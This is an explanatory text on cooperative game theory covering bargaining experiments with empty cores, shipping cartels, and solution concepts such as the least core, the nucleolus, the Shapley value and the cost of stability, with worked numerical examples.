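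| Core | v(AB), v(AC), v(BC) | All three agreed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 140, 100, 90 | 14.4% | 84% |
| Empty | 140, 120, 70 | 6.9% | 86% |
| One division | 130, 90, 80 | 42.7% | 84% |
| One division | 130, 110, 60 | 25.3% | 84% |
| Larger | 130, 80, 60 | 75.7% | 93% |
| Larger | 130, 100, 40 | 41.1% | 86% |
| Largest | 90, 50, 40 | 89.9% | 93% |
| Largest | 90, 70, 20 | 89.8% | 92% |

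Efficiency is the average share of the 150 points that the players collected. For the empty-core games, Leng's text puts it at 74.38% and 76.18%, but the payoffs Leng reports come to 84% and 86% of 150. The figures in the text are about eight-ninths of these. The empty-core games had eight sets of participants and the others had nine, so dividing by nine instead of eight may explain the gap. If the payoffs are right, players with an empty core wasted no more of the reward than players whose core had one division. They broke up more often, but A and B gave up only 10 points by leaving C out, compared with 20 in the one-division games.

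Bargaining was quickest when the core was empty. In the last 15 rounds, it took just under 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 seconds in games whose core contained a single division and usually longer in games with larger cores. Only one of the 1,440 empty-core rounds ended without a deal, compared with about 5% of the rounds with the largest cores. Leng suggests that players need more time to negotiate when they form the full team more often.

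In the first empty-core game, each player also earned roughly the same with either partner, as each firm does at (55, 45, 25) in the three-firm game. Payments of (75, 65, 25) would satisfy every pair if the players had 165 points, and the actual divisions were close to these payments. When they made a deal, A and B averaged 74.6 and 65.4, A and C averaged 78.4 and 21.4, and B and C averaged 63.3 and 26.7. The fit was looser in the second game, where the corresponding payments are (95, 45, 25) but A averaged only 84.7 with B and 89.1 with C.

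*Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021) uses a game in which all the pairs are equally strong. Three players can share 300 points and any two can share 260, so satisfying every pair would take 390. A randomly chosen player proposes a two-way or three-way deal and a division of the points. If everyone in the proposed deal accepts, the round ends; otherwise, one of the other two players makes the next proposal. In 720 plays of two versions of this game, players made 623 two-way deals and 96 three-way deals, and failed to agree once.

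Participants left people out more often as they gained experience. In the version just described, pairs made 60% of the deals in the first five rounds and 94% in the last five. Pairs also learned to share equally, and by the final round more than 80% did so.

The other version gave every player an extra 100 points whatever happened. This did not change what anyone could gain from a deal, yet pairs rose from 78% to 95% of outcomes. Funaki and colleagues suggest that players felt less guilty about dropping someone who would still receive 100 points.

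### How much the core itself explains

Shinoda and Funaki's main experiment seems to confirm that an empty core breaks up teams. They had 360 students play ten three-player games with 120 to share, five with an empty core and five without. All three players agreed in 82 of the 600 outcomes when the core was empty and in 285 of the 600 when it was not.

However, the two sets of games also differed in other ways. In four of the five empty-core games, A and B could earn the full 120 alone, so admitting C added nothing. In the fifth, A and B could earn 100, A and C 90, and B and C 70. The best comparison for this fifth game is one with the same values except that v(BC) is 50, which is just low enough for the core to contain one division, (70, 30, 20). That game produced only slightly more three-way deals, 31 out of 120 compared with 26, and just one of the 31 used the core division.

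Leng's players reacted much more strongly when the core went from empty to a single division. But every pair's value fell by 10 in that comparison, which doubled the loss from leaving C out, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the core and how much from the larger loss.

Leng's data offer better evidence that the size of the core matters. In the four games where the core contained one division or was slightly larger, A and B could always earn 130 together, and an equal split was never stable. Only the values of the other two pairs fell as the core grew. Three-way deals were more common with the larger core, rising from 42.7% to 75.7% in one comparison and from 25.3% to 41.1% in the other.

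The average payoffs may explain this. When v(AC) was 90 and v(BC) was 80, A averaged 69.0 and B averaged 60.9 as a pair, compared with 65.6 and 60.6 in three-way deals, so they gained nothing by including C. When those values were 80 and 60, C had less to offer either of them and accepted about 14 points. A and B then averaged 69.0 and 65.7 with C, compared with 67.5 and 62.5 without C.

The games with the largest cores are weaker evidence about core size. In those games, A and B would have lost 60 points by leaving C out, and an equal split was stable for the first time. Shinoda and Funaki's results have the same problem. Of their ten games, the one with the most three-way deals, 109 out of 120, was also the only one whose core includes the equal split, and 69 of those deals were equal splits. Equal splits also mattered in the matching markets that He and colleagues studied.

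Across all ten games, Shinoda and Funaki estimate that a three-way deal became about one percentage point more likely for each point less that the pairs required, whether or not the available 120 points were enough to meet that requirement. The pattern had exceptions. A game with 15 points to spare produced 63 three-way deals, but one with 25 to spare produced only 51.

People also exclude each other when the core is not empty. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), one player is indispensable, the other two are interchangeable, and all three together earn more than any pair. Giving everything to the indispensable player is always stable, so the core is never empty. But when players bargained in five minutes of free chat, indispensable players got high payoffs only by leaving one of the others out. Many groups shared equally, and in a separate version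 of the game, a player who added nothing to any coalition still received about a fifth of the full team's reward on average.

### Equal splits as threats

In 1972, the mathematician and economist Reinhard Selten proposed a weaker test, the equal division core, which may be closer to how people bargain. It assumes that a coalition will leave only if splitting its value equally would make every member better off. In the three-firm game, (50, 40, 30) passes. A and B together receive 90 and could earn 100 on their own, but an equal split would give A only the 50 it already has. The equal split of 120 fails because A and B would each rise from 40 to 50 by leaving. The equal division core always contains the core, and it is not empty in any of Shinoda and Funaki's ten games.

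Selten's equal division core describes the three-way deals well when there is a core. Of the 285 deals in those games, 240 were in the equal division core, including 185 that were also in the core. It does much worse when the core is empty, which is where a substitute would be most useful. Only 22 of the 82 three-way deals in those games passed Selten's test, and 16 of them came from the one game in which C had something to add. Another 42 were equal splits of the full 120, which A and B could easily have improved on. So most of the groups that stayed together without a stable division seem to have settled on an obviously fair one.

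Selten's test also applies to pairs, where it revealed a threat that players seldom considered. To keep A from joining B, C often gave A so much that B and C would both have done better by pairing up and sharing equally. In the three-firm game, for example, C might keep 20 of the 80 it earns with A, although it would get 35 from an equal split with B. B and C formed a pair in at most 48 of the 1,200 outcomes. The cycle of offers described earlier needs B and C to make a deal in its third step, and real players usually stopped before then.

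### Changing the rules of bargaining

In half of Shinoda and Funaki's groups, players could send each other public messages. This raised the chance of a three-way deal by about 14 percentage points. The chance rose by roughly another 16 points when the same three people also stayed together for all ten games. Keeping the group together without chat had little effect. The players wrote few messages, so it is hard to tell why chat helped, though some groups that stayed together used it to plan future rounds.

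John Nash proposed a more drastic change, the agencies method, in which players vote for one another until one of them becomes the agent for all. The agent then divides the full reward, and nobody can refuse the division. In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, Nash traces the idea to a talk on the evolution of cooperation in nature that he gave at a summer science camp.

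In 2012, Nagel, Nash and colleagues tested the method on people in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*, using the ten games that Shinoda and Funaki later adopted. According to Shinoda and Funaki, nearly all the groups formed the full team, and more than half of those teams shared the reward equally.

The method does not create a stable division where none exists. A and B could still earn more without C, but they can no longer leave once they have elected an agent. Nagel and colleagues kept the same people in the same roles, so a player could punish a greedy agent in later rounds. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would work among strangers who meet once.

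Formal procedures can also make full cooperation less common. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental Nash program*, studied four-player games with non-empty cores under two procedures that should in theory lead to full cooperation. Groups cooperated fully more often when they could negotiate freely. In one of the formal procedures, if anyone rejects a player's proposal, that player must leave with only what they can earn alone, so a single refusal rules out the full team.

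### Deals that players can reopen

The cycle of offers had little chance to develop in the experiments where pairs formed so quickly. Shinoda and Funaki made players wait 15 seconds before accepting an offer, which allowed time for a rival bid, but nobody could back out of a completed deal. In Funaki and colleagues' game, an accepted proposal ended the round. These results show that an empty core leads to exclusion when the first deal is final, but not what happens when players can still back out of it.

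Tremewan and Vanberg (2016), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let players reopen a deal at any moment. Groups of three received 12 points per second for as long as at least two members agreed on how to divide them, until they had received 360. Players proposed a division by clicking on it and could switch to another whenever they liked. Any two could control all 12 points, so satisfying every pair would have taken 18 and the core was empty. Each of the 72 participants played 20 rounds. The last ten went as follows:

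| Division of the 12 points | Share of the time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal three-way split, (4, 4, 4) | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Equal split between two, (6, 6, 0) | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal split between two | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal three-way split | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

With these rules, the players did cycle. More than half of the moves away from an equal two-way split led to a new pair that included the outsider. When an unequal pair broke up, the outsider most often joined the member who had been getting less. Players mostly looked at their immediate pay, and 78% of the proposals they accepted gave them at least as much as they were already getting.

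The three-way equal split lasted about three times as long as any other kind, although any two players could have raised their pay from 4 to 6 each by dropping the third. Some players also rewarded loyalty. In the early rounds, they were less likely to take a better offer if their current partner had previously turned down tempting ones, but this effect faded with experience.

Taking turns as the outsider did not reliably equalize the players' totals. In 45% of the games every player finished with at least a quarter of the points, but in 15% someone finished with less than a twelfth. The players lost nothing by switching, because payments paused whenever no two of them agreed, and every group collected its full 360. A business that had to stop work during each renegotiation would do worse.

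### Cartels as a response to an empty core

Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that firms in some industries form cartels because competition among them has no stable outcome. His argument concerns costs that a firm pays in full if it operates at all but can avoid by staying idle. For example, suppose a ship can carry two loads and costs 6 to sail, however full it is. Three customers would each pay up to 5 to send one load, and the route has more ships than it needs.

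One full ship creates a gain of 10 − 6 = 4. A second ship would cost 6 and carry only one more load, worth 5, so the best plan is to leave one load behind. But any two customers can get the whole gain of 4 by hiring a ship at cost, so this is the three-player majority game again, with an empty core.

No market price solves the problem either. Below 3 per load, even a full ship loses money. At 3, owners break even only if their ships are full, so they would offer space for two loads or four, but customers want space for three. At any price between 3 and 5, every owner of an idle ship has a reason to sail. With four customers, though, two full ships at 3 per load would be stable.

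The owners could end the instability by agreeing to send one ship, charge 4 per load and keep the others in port. Without such an agreement, an idle owner could take both customers for 3.50 each and earn 1. Telser thinks a cartel like this may help a market work, and that banning it could do harm. But an ordinary cartel would also restrict sailings and keep prices above cost, so regulators cannot tell from the agreement alone whether it stabilizes a market with an empty core or exploits customers.

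The problem is also smaller when each ship is small compared with the market. With 101 customers, 50 full ships would create a gain of 200, and satisfying every pair of customers would take 202. The core is still empty, but the shortfall of 2 is only 1% of the gain, and a small cost of switching ships might keep customers where they are.

Ocean shipping became the main test of the argument. Liner companies, which run scheduled services carrying many customers' cargo, formed groups called conferences that set rates jointly on particular routes. These agreements were legal and lasted for more than a century. Sjostrom (1989), in *Collusion in Ocean Shipping*, tested the predictions of an empty-core model and a cartel model against data on conferences and concluded that the evidence favored the empty core. Pirrong (1992), in *An Application of Core Theory to the Analysis of Ocean Shipping Markets*,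 defended conferences as a check on instability.

Most economists who have studied conferences seem to disagree. Bockrath (2016) describes a large literature in which conferences behave like profit-maximizing cartels and hold back international trade, and a smaller one that treats them as a necessary evil. Sjostrom (1993), in *Antitrust Immunity for Shipping Conferences*, notes that the US Federal Maritime Commission supported exempting conferences from antitrust law, while the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice opposed it.

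In 1998, the United States required conferences to let their members depart confidentially from the agreed terms. Bockrath reports that this and later reforms largely ended the conference system. Liner companies had been exempt from antitrust law for almost all of their 140-year history, so until then nobody could observe how they would behave under normal competition. *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping* therefore treats deregulation as a before-and-after test of the economic arguments for collusion.

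The test is imperfect because the companies replaced conferences with alliances. Alliances do not set prices, but their members pool ships and coordinate services over wider areas than most conferences covered. A critic of Telser can point out that liner shipping survived without joint price-setting. A supporter can reply that the companies still coordinate how many ships sail, and that this part of the agreement keeps the idle owner in port in the example above.

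## Computing the least core and choosing a division in it

When no division satisfies every coalition, some come much closer than others. The least core is the set of divisions that minimize the largest gain any coalition could make by leaving.

The idea grew out of work on large markets. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, studied traders whose preferences can leave the core empty. A trader might want either a car or a boat, for example, but have no use for half of each. One can relax the core's inequalities by a small amount ε in two ways. A division x is in the strong ε-core if

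x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition.

It is in the weak ε-core if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − |S|ε for the same coalitions,

where |S| is the number of members of S. The strong version allows every coalition an excess of up to ε, whatever its size. The weak version allows ε per member, which is more lenient when ε is positive. "ε-core" without an adjective normally means the strong version.

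As ε falls, the strong ε-core shrinks and eventually becomes empty. The least core is the strong ε-core at the smallest ε for which it still contains a division. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* (Derks, Peters and Sudhölter, 2013) describes it as the intersection of all non-empty ε-cores. The two descriptions agree because each ε-core contains all those with a smaller ε. *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977) relates the least core to several other solutions.

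### The linear program

To find the least core, we solve this problem:

minimize ε

subject to x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than N.

The unknowns are the players' payments and the tolerance ε. The earlier program, which tested whether a stable division exists, let the total payment rise until every coalition was satisfied. This one keeps the total at v(N) and lets ε rise instead.

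The linear program always has an optimal solution when there are at least two players. Any division satisfies all the inequalities if ε is set to that division's largest excess, so a feasible solution exists. There is also a lower limit on ε. A coalition and its outsiders together always receive v(N), so their two excesses have a fixed sum, and the larger excess is at least half of it. A linear program with a feasible solution and a lower limit on its objective always reaches a minimum.

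In the three-firm game, the pairs require

a + b ≥ 100 − ε, a + c ≥ 80 − ε and b + c ≥ 70 − ε.

Adding the three inequalities gives 2 × 120 ≥ 250 − 3ε, so ε is at least 10/3. At that value, all three must hold with equality. A and B together receive 96⅔, which leaves 23⅓ for C. In the same way, B gets 43⅓ and A gets 53⅓. No single firm has a positive excess, so this is the only division in the least core.

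| Division | Excess of AB | Excess of AC | Excess of BC | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (40, 40, 40) | 20 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Shapley value, (46⅔, 41⅔, 31⅔) | 11⅔ | 1⅔ | −3⅓ | 11⅔ |
| Least core, (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓) | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

Balanced weights give a shortcut for other games. Multiplying the inequalities by the weights and adding them up, as in the proof of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, gives

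ε ≥ [Σ δ(S)v(S) − v(N)] / Σ δ(S),

where the sums leave out the grand coalition. By duality, the highest of these lower limits is the least-core value. Weights of ½ on the three pairs give (125 − 120)/1.5 = 10/3. In the four-player game where players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 48 and player 1 can earn 30 with any one of them, the weighted total was 62 and the weights add up to 5/3. The least-core value is therefore 2 ÷ 5/3 = 1.2, and the division is (13.2, 15.6, 15.6, 15.6).

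Instead of minimizing the largest excess, a team could minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the excesses, an approach Derks and colleagues study. In the three-firm game, every division that pays A at least 50, B at least 40 and C at least 20 does this. One of them is (50, 50, 20), under which A and C could gain 10 by leaving together, while the other pairs could gain nothing. This method treats one large excess the same as three small ones with the same total, which is a serious weakness if a single departure is enough to break up the team.

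### When ε is negative

If v(AB) is only 80, the same sum gives 240 ≥ 230 − 3ε, so the smallest possible ε is −10/3. The core is not empty, and the least core is the single division (46⅔, 36⅔, 36⅔), which gives each pair 3⅓ more than it could earn alone. A negative least-core value is a safety margin: in this case, the division stays in the core even if the estimate for each pair is off by up to 3⅓.

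*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) interprets a positive ε as the smallest uniform tax on smaller groups that would make a stable division possible. It interprets a negative ε as a subsidy to those groups, increased until only the most secure divisions remain.

Some definitions of the least core require ε to be zero or more. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (Charan, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) uses one to divide the income of farmers who sell carbon credits together. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses one to assign credit to the parts of an image that a computer classifies. Both papers also apply the inequality to the grand coalition, whose excess is always zero, so ε could not be negative even without the requirement. With v(AB) = 80, their least core is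 the entire core, a triangle with corners at (50, 40, 30), (50, 30, 40) and (40, 40, 40).

In a companion paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) use the other convention, leaving out the grand coalition so that ε can be negative. The two conventions agree whenever the core is empty, but when it is not, only the version with negative values helps a team choose a division within it.

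Iñarra and colleagues define the excess with the opposite sign, as x(S) − v(S), so a coalition with a reason to leave has a negative excess. They then make the smallest excess as large as possible, which gives the same divisions.

### ε as the cost of leaving

Suppose that any group leaving the three-firm project would lose 4 in legal fees and interrupted work. Under the least-core division, no pair would leave, because none could gain more than 3⅓. Under the Shapley value, A and B would still leave, since they would gain 11⅔ before paying the 4. The lowest exit cost at which some division of the 120 can hold is 3⅓. Loyalty has the same effect if the members of each pair would together give up that much to stay. Without either, keeping the three firms together would take the subsidy of 5 calculated earlier.

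The least core uses the same ε for a pair as for a group of fifty. If ε is 10, each member of the pair might have to give up 5 by staying, while each member of the larger group gives up only 0.20. Using the same ε is reasonable if a departing group pays a single termination fee. It makes less sense if each member would have to move house or learn a new job, because the total burden of leaving then grows with the size of the group.

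The weak ε-core avoids this objection by allowing each coalition a shortfall of ε per member. Its smallest non-empty version, the weak least core, is easy to find once we know the payments with the smallest total that satisfy every coalition smaller than the full team. We divide the difference between that total and v(N) equally among the members. In the three-firm game, these payments are (55, 45, 25), which add up to 5 more than v(N), so each firm gives up 1⅔. The resulting division happens to be the same as before.

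In the four-player game, the two rules give different divisions. The payments with the lowest total that would keep every group from leaving are (14, 16, 16, 16), which add up to 2 more than the joint reward. Under the per-person rule, each player therefore gives up 0.5, and the division is (13.5, 15.5, 15.5, 15.5). The group of three could then gain 1.5 by leaving and each blocking pair could gain 1, which is 0.5 per person in each case. Under the flat rule, each of these coalitions could gain 1.2, which is 0.6 per person for the pairs and 0.4 for the group of three.

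The choice between a flat ε and a per-member ε matters most in large groups. In the shipping example, three customers had 4 to share and any two could earn all of it. Under equal shares, a pair could gain 1.33 by leaving, or 0.67 each. With 101 customers and 200 to share, a group of 100 could leave and earn the full 200, which is 1.98 more than their equal shares. The flat ε is higher than with three customers, but the gain per person has fallen to about 0.02. Per-member terms make it easiest to understand Shapley and Shubik's conclusion that sufficiently large markets have outcomes no coalition could profitably upset.

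Per-member allowances can also cause problems when the core is empty. Young and colleagues point out that some players may get less than they could earn alone, and that players who contribute nothing may still be assigned a share. Suppose a firm D joins the three firms but never changes what any group can earn. The cheapest payments are now (55, 45, 25, 0), and each of the four firms must give up 1.25, so D would have to pay to belong to a project that gives it nothing. The flat rule leaves D with zero and the other payments unchanged.

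The rules can also differ when the core is not empty. Young and colleagues describe three towns that could build a joint water system and save $1.6 million. Towns 1 and 2 could save $0.4 million as a pair, as could towns 2 and 3. Towns 1 and 3, which lie on either side of town 2, could save nothing without it. The flat rule gives each town a third of the savings, because the single towns' claims limit ε. The per-member rule gives town 2 $0.8 million and the others $0.4 million each. An official from town 2 could fairly argue that the flat rule ignores the town's position in the middle.

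### The nucleolus

The least core can contain many divisions, and a computer will return whichever one its method reaches. Kera and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be in a game that divides credit among six inputs to a machine-learning model. Four useful inputs add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the model's score. Two "distractors" add 5 each, but their presence removes a bonus of 60 that the four useful inputs would otherwise add together. All six inputs therefore add a total of 50, while the four useful ones alone would add 100.

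| Input | Returned by a solver | Smallest sum of squares | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 7 |
| Adds 8 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Adds 12 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13 |
| Adds 14 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Distractor 2 | −25 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Largest excess | 30 | 30 | 30 | 56 |

The divisions in the first three columns of numbers are all in the least core. The solver gave one distractor credit and the other a large penalty, although the two are identical. The least-core division with the smallest sum of squared payments gives both distractors the same amount, but it also gives the same credit to inputs that add 6 and 14.

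The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, extends the principle behind the least core by making the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on until only one division remains. In the table, it gives each useful input its own contribution plus 7.5.

A bankruptcy problem from the Talmud shows the steps. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate worth 200, and the Talmud awards them 50, 75 and 75. According to Iñarra and colleagues, scholars could explain its awards for estates of 100 and 300 but attributed those for the estate of 200 to a copying error.

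To turn the problem into a game, let a coalition's value be whatever would remain after paying the outsiders' claims in full, or zero if nothing would remain. Creditors 2 and 3 together have a value of 100, and every other coalition smaller than all three has a value of zero. The values of creditor 1 and the pair 23 total 100, and they have 200 to share. Splitting the extra 100 equally gives each side 50 more than its value, which is the best we can do for whichever side gains less. Creditor 1 therefore gets 50, and creditors 2 and 3 get 150 between them. The least core contains every split of that 150 that gives each of them at least 50.

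We now keep those two excesses at −50 and look at the other coalitions. The largest remaining excess belongs to whichever of creditors 2 and 3 receives less, so we minimize it by giving them 75 each. This gives (50, 75, 75), which is the Talmud's award. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved in 1985 that the nucleolus always agrees with the Talmud's principle for two people, which awards each claimant whatever the other concedes and splits the disputed remainder equally.

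The same steps work when the core is empty. In an example from Garcia-Segador and colleagues, four companies have 100 to share. Company 1 could earn 32 alone and the others 88 together, so at least one side must be at least 10 short. The least core leaves each side exactly 10 short, so company 1 gets 22 and the others get 78 together. This still leaves a small triangle of divisions, in which company 2 gets between 32 and 34, company 3 between 29 and 31, and company 4 between 13 and 15.

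Three other coalitions limit those payments. Together, companies 3 and 4 could earn 54, companies 1, 2 and 3 could earn 95, and companies 1, 2 and 4 could earn 79. No matter how the 78 is split, the three excesses add up to 28. Making them equal, at about 9.33 each, gives the nucleolus, which is approximately (22, 33.33, 30.33, 14.33).

There is never more than one such division. If two different divisions had equally good lists of excesses, their midpoint would give each coalition the average of its two excesses. The midpoint's list would be lower at the first place where the two divisions disagree, so neither could have been the best.

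A result by Elon Kohlberg lets a team check a proposed nucleolus without repeating the optimization. A division is the nucleolus exactly when, for every cutoff, the coalitions with an excess at or above it form a balanced collection. The least-core division (50, 50, 100) of the Talmud estate fails this test. Its largest excesses belong to creditor 1, creditor 2, and the pair of creditors 2 and 3. Creditor 3 appears only in the pair, so the pair must have a weight of 1, which leaves no weight for creditor 2 alone. We can improve the division by moving money from creditor 3 to creditor 2, which helps creditor 2 without hurting the other two coalitions.

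Some definitions of the nucleolus consider only divisions that pay each player at least its solo value, so the result can lie outside the least core. In the earlier example, where players 1 and 2 can earn 2 together, player 3 can earn 1 alone, and all three together earn only 2, the least core gives player 3 just ½. Paying player 3 the required 1 raises the pair's excess from ½ to 1. Maschler and colleagues show that the nucleolus always lies in the least core if adding a player to a group always yields at least as much as the group and the player could earn separately. All superadditive games meet this condition.

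### Two new alternatives

The least core lowers every coalition's claim by the same amount, even if most coalitions were already satisfied. Garcia-Segador and colleagues propose lowering each claim by its own amount. They choose the reductions that give a non-empty core with the smallest sum of squares, and call the resulting core the least-square core. A coalition that already receives at least its value needs no reduction.

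For the four companies, this gives (22.26, 32.64, 29.89, 15.21). Companies 2, 3 and 4 could together gain 10.26 by leaving, slightly more than the 10 they could gain under the nucleolus, but the sum of the squared reductions falls slightly, from about 467 to 464. The two rules could disagree more in other games. The process described earlier, in which dissatisfied coalitions pull payments in their own favor, lowers the same sum of squares, so the least-square core can also represent the division that repeated complaints might lead to.

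Simulations suggest that the least-square core usually contains a single division when there are many players, and the paper proves that the probability of this approaches 1 under a condition on how the games are distributed. If the original core is not empty, however, no claim needs to be reduced, so the least-square core is the whole core. The team then still needs the nucleolus or another rule to choose one division.

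Kera and colleagues keep the goal of the least core but make it easier to compute. Their entropic least core replaces the largest excess with

η log Σ exp(e(S)/η),

where e(S) is the excess of coalition S, the sum covers every coalition except the grand coalition, and the "temperature" η is a positive number. The exponential gives large excesses much more influence than small ones. For the equal split in the three-firm game, where the largest excess is 20, the formula gives about 21.8 when η is 10 and almost exactly 20 when η is 1.

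For each η, exactly one division minimizes this formula. That division's largest excess is within η log(2ⁿ − 2) of the least-core value, where n is the number of players. With 16 players and η = 0.002, this bound is about 0.02. As η approaches zero, the division approaches the nucleolus, but for any positive η it is only an approximation.

The formula is smooth, so a computer can improve the payments step by step instead of solving a series of linear programs. In a 16-player game based on housing data, this took about five seconds. The standard nucleolus method took an average of 36 minutes when it finished, and half of the runs did not finish within an hour. The new method still requires the values of all 65,534 smaller coalitions, unless one accepts the errors from sampling them.

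### When the Shapley value is also stable

Many teams would prefer to pay people according to their average contribution, as the Shapley value does, if this gave no one a reason to leave. The Shapley value never gives anyone a reason to leave in a convex game, but it does in the three-firm game with v(AB) = 90. With v(AB) = 80, the Shapley value is (43⅓, 38⅓, 38⅓), which is in the core even though the game is not convex. If the other values stay the same, it remains in the core as long as v(AB) is at most 82.5.

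When v(AB) = 80, the Shapley value gives A and B only 1⅔ more than they could earn as a pair, while the nucleolus gives every pair a margin of 3⅓. The smaller margin may be acceptable for a division that rewards contributions if the forecasts are reliable, but the nucleolus is safer if they could easily be wrong by 2 or 3.

The two rules also use different information. Suppose that in the original three-firm game, A discovers that it could earn 10 alone. The Shapley value rises by 3⅓ for A and falls by 1⅔ for each of the others, giving (50, 40, 30). The nucleolus does not change, because it already gives A 53⅓, far more than 10. Iñarra and colleagues cite a proof that the nucleolus always depends on at most 2(n − 1) coalitions. Mistakes about most of the other values therefore don't affect the payments, but a mistake about one of the few that matter can change them considerably. The Shapley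 value depends on every coalition, so each error has a smaller effect.

### When a larger reward lowers someone's pay

A team might also want to promise that nobody will lose money by helping it earn more. Coalitional monotonicity requires that if one coalition's value rises and everything else stays the same, no member of that coalition receives less. The Shapley value has this property because a higher value for a coalition can only increase its members' contributions.

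H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that, for games with five or more players, no rule that always chooses a core division when there is one can provide the same guarantee. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players and found infinitely many such rules that do provide the guarantee with three.

*Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) presents games that show why four players are enough. Player 1 or 2 can earn 12 by pairing with player 3 or 4. Adding a third member to such a pair earns nothing more, and all four together earn 24. In every core division, players 1 and 2 each receive t, and players 3 and 4 each receive 12 − t.

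Suppose that players 2, 3 and 4 find a way to earn the full 24 without player 1. Player 1 must then get nothing. But player 1 could still earn 12 with either player 3 or player 4, so players 3 and 4 must each receive 12 to stay. This leaves nothing for player 2, so if t was positive, player 2's pay has fallen even though player 2 helped make the improvement.

A rule could avoid this by choosing t = 0 from the start, which gives 12 each to players 3 and 4. But suppose players 1, 2 and 4 instead find a way to earn 24 without player 3. By the same reasoning, players 1 and 2 must now get 12 each, and player 4's pay falls from 12 to 0. No choice of t protects everyone from both possibilities.

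A weaker promise is that nobody will lose if only the full team's reward rises. The nucleolus breaks even this one. In another of Arin's games, player 1 and any two of the other three players can earn 4, and no smaller group or group without player 1 can earn anything. If all four together also earn 4, the only core division gives everything to player 1. If the full team's reward rises to 8, the payments change as follows:

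| Rule | Total of 4 | Total of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Per-member nucleolus | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 1, 1) |
| Shapley value | (2, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (3, 1⅔, 1⅔, 1⅔) |

The team's income doubles, but the nucleolus cuts player 1's pay in half. It gives each of players 2, 3 and 4 the same margin as the group of three that leaves that player out. This requires paying each of them 2, which leaves 2 for player 1. Player 1 would be better off if the team turned down the extra income. When costs are shared, the same flaw can reduce one participant's bill when a project goes over budget. Young and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for public works. They favor a less familiar version of the nucleolus that adjusts claims in proportion to their size.

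The per-member nucleolus, which divides each coalition's excess by its number of members, avoids the problem. When only v(N) rises, it gives every player an equal share of the increase, because this lowers every coalition's excess per member by the same amount. The Shapley value also divides the increase equally, but it is not in the core when the total is 4, because player 1 and any two others together receive only 3⅓ and could earn 4 on their own.

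Even the per-member rule can lower a member's pay when the full team and a smaller group containing that member both improve. Arin gives an example in which six players share 10, and player 1 can earn 4 with any four of the others. The per-member nucleolus gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others. When players 1 through 5 become able to earn 8 together and the full team's reward rises to 12, player 1's pay falls to about 4.10. Both games are convex, so the team could instead use the Shapley value, which would increase player 1's pay after the change and still leave no group with a reason to leave.

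## Holding a team together with subsidies, exit penalties or smaller teams

The original three-firm game has no stable division because satisfying all three pairs requires 125 and the firms earn only 120. An outsider could supply the missing 5, a court or regulator could charge groups for leaving, or A and B could work without C.

| Remedy | Payments to A, B and C | Cost | Open to rival offers? |
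|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 5 if all three stay | (55, 45, 25) | 5 from an outside funder | No |
| Charge of 3⅓ on any group that leaves | (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓) | Nothing while the team holds | No |
| A and B work without C | (50, 50, 0) | 20 in lost earnings | Yes |

Dropping C costs the most, and C could still lure A or B away. C can win A over whenever A gets less than 80, and B whenever B gets less than 70. A and B would need 150 together to rule out both offers, but together they earn only 100.

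The subsidy works only if the firms lose it when anyone leaves. If A and B could leave and still collect the 5, v(AB) would rise to 105. Satisfying every pair would then take 127.5, but the full team would have only 125.

### The cost of stability

In 2009 Bachrach and colleagues defined the "cost of stability" as the smallest outside payment to the grand coalition that makes the core non-empty. The members can divide the payment however they like. It raises v(N) by Δ and leaves every other coalition's value unchanged.

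The Bondareva–Shapley theorem determines how large Δ has to be. For every set of balanced weights, which add up to 1 for each player, v(N) + Δ must be at least Σ δ(S)v(S). If the core is empty, the cost of stability is therefore

max Σ δ(S)v(S) − v(N),

where the maximum is over all sets of balanced weights. For the three firms this is 125 − 120 = 5. For the four-player game in which the full team earns 60, it is 62 − 60 = 2.

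A funder can also use the weights to decide which claims to check. AB has a weight of ½, so every unit that A and B add to their claimed value raises the required subsidy by half a unit. If they persuaded the funder that they would earn 110 without C, the subsidy would double to 10.

The same calculation works when a team shares a cost. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, three hospitals need X-ray machines. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve two hospitals, while an advanced one costs $9 million and can serve all three. The advanced machine is cheaper than two standard ones, but however the hospitals split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million in total and would rather buy a standard machine. The mayor solves this by contributing $3 million, which leaves each hospital paying $2 million.

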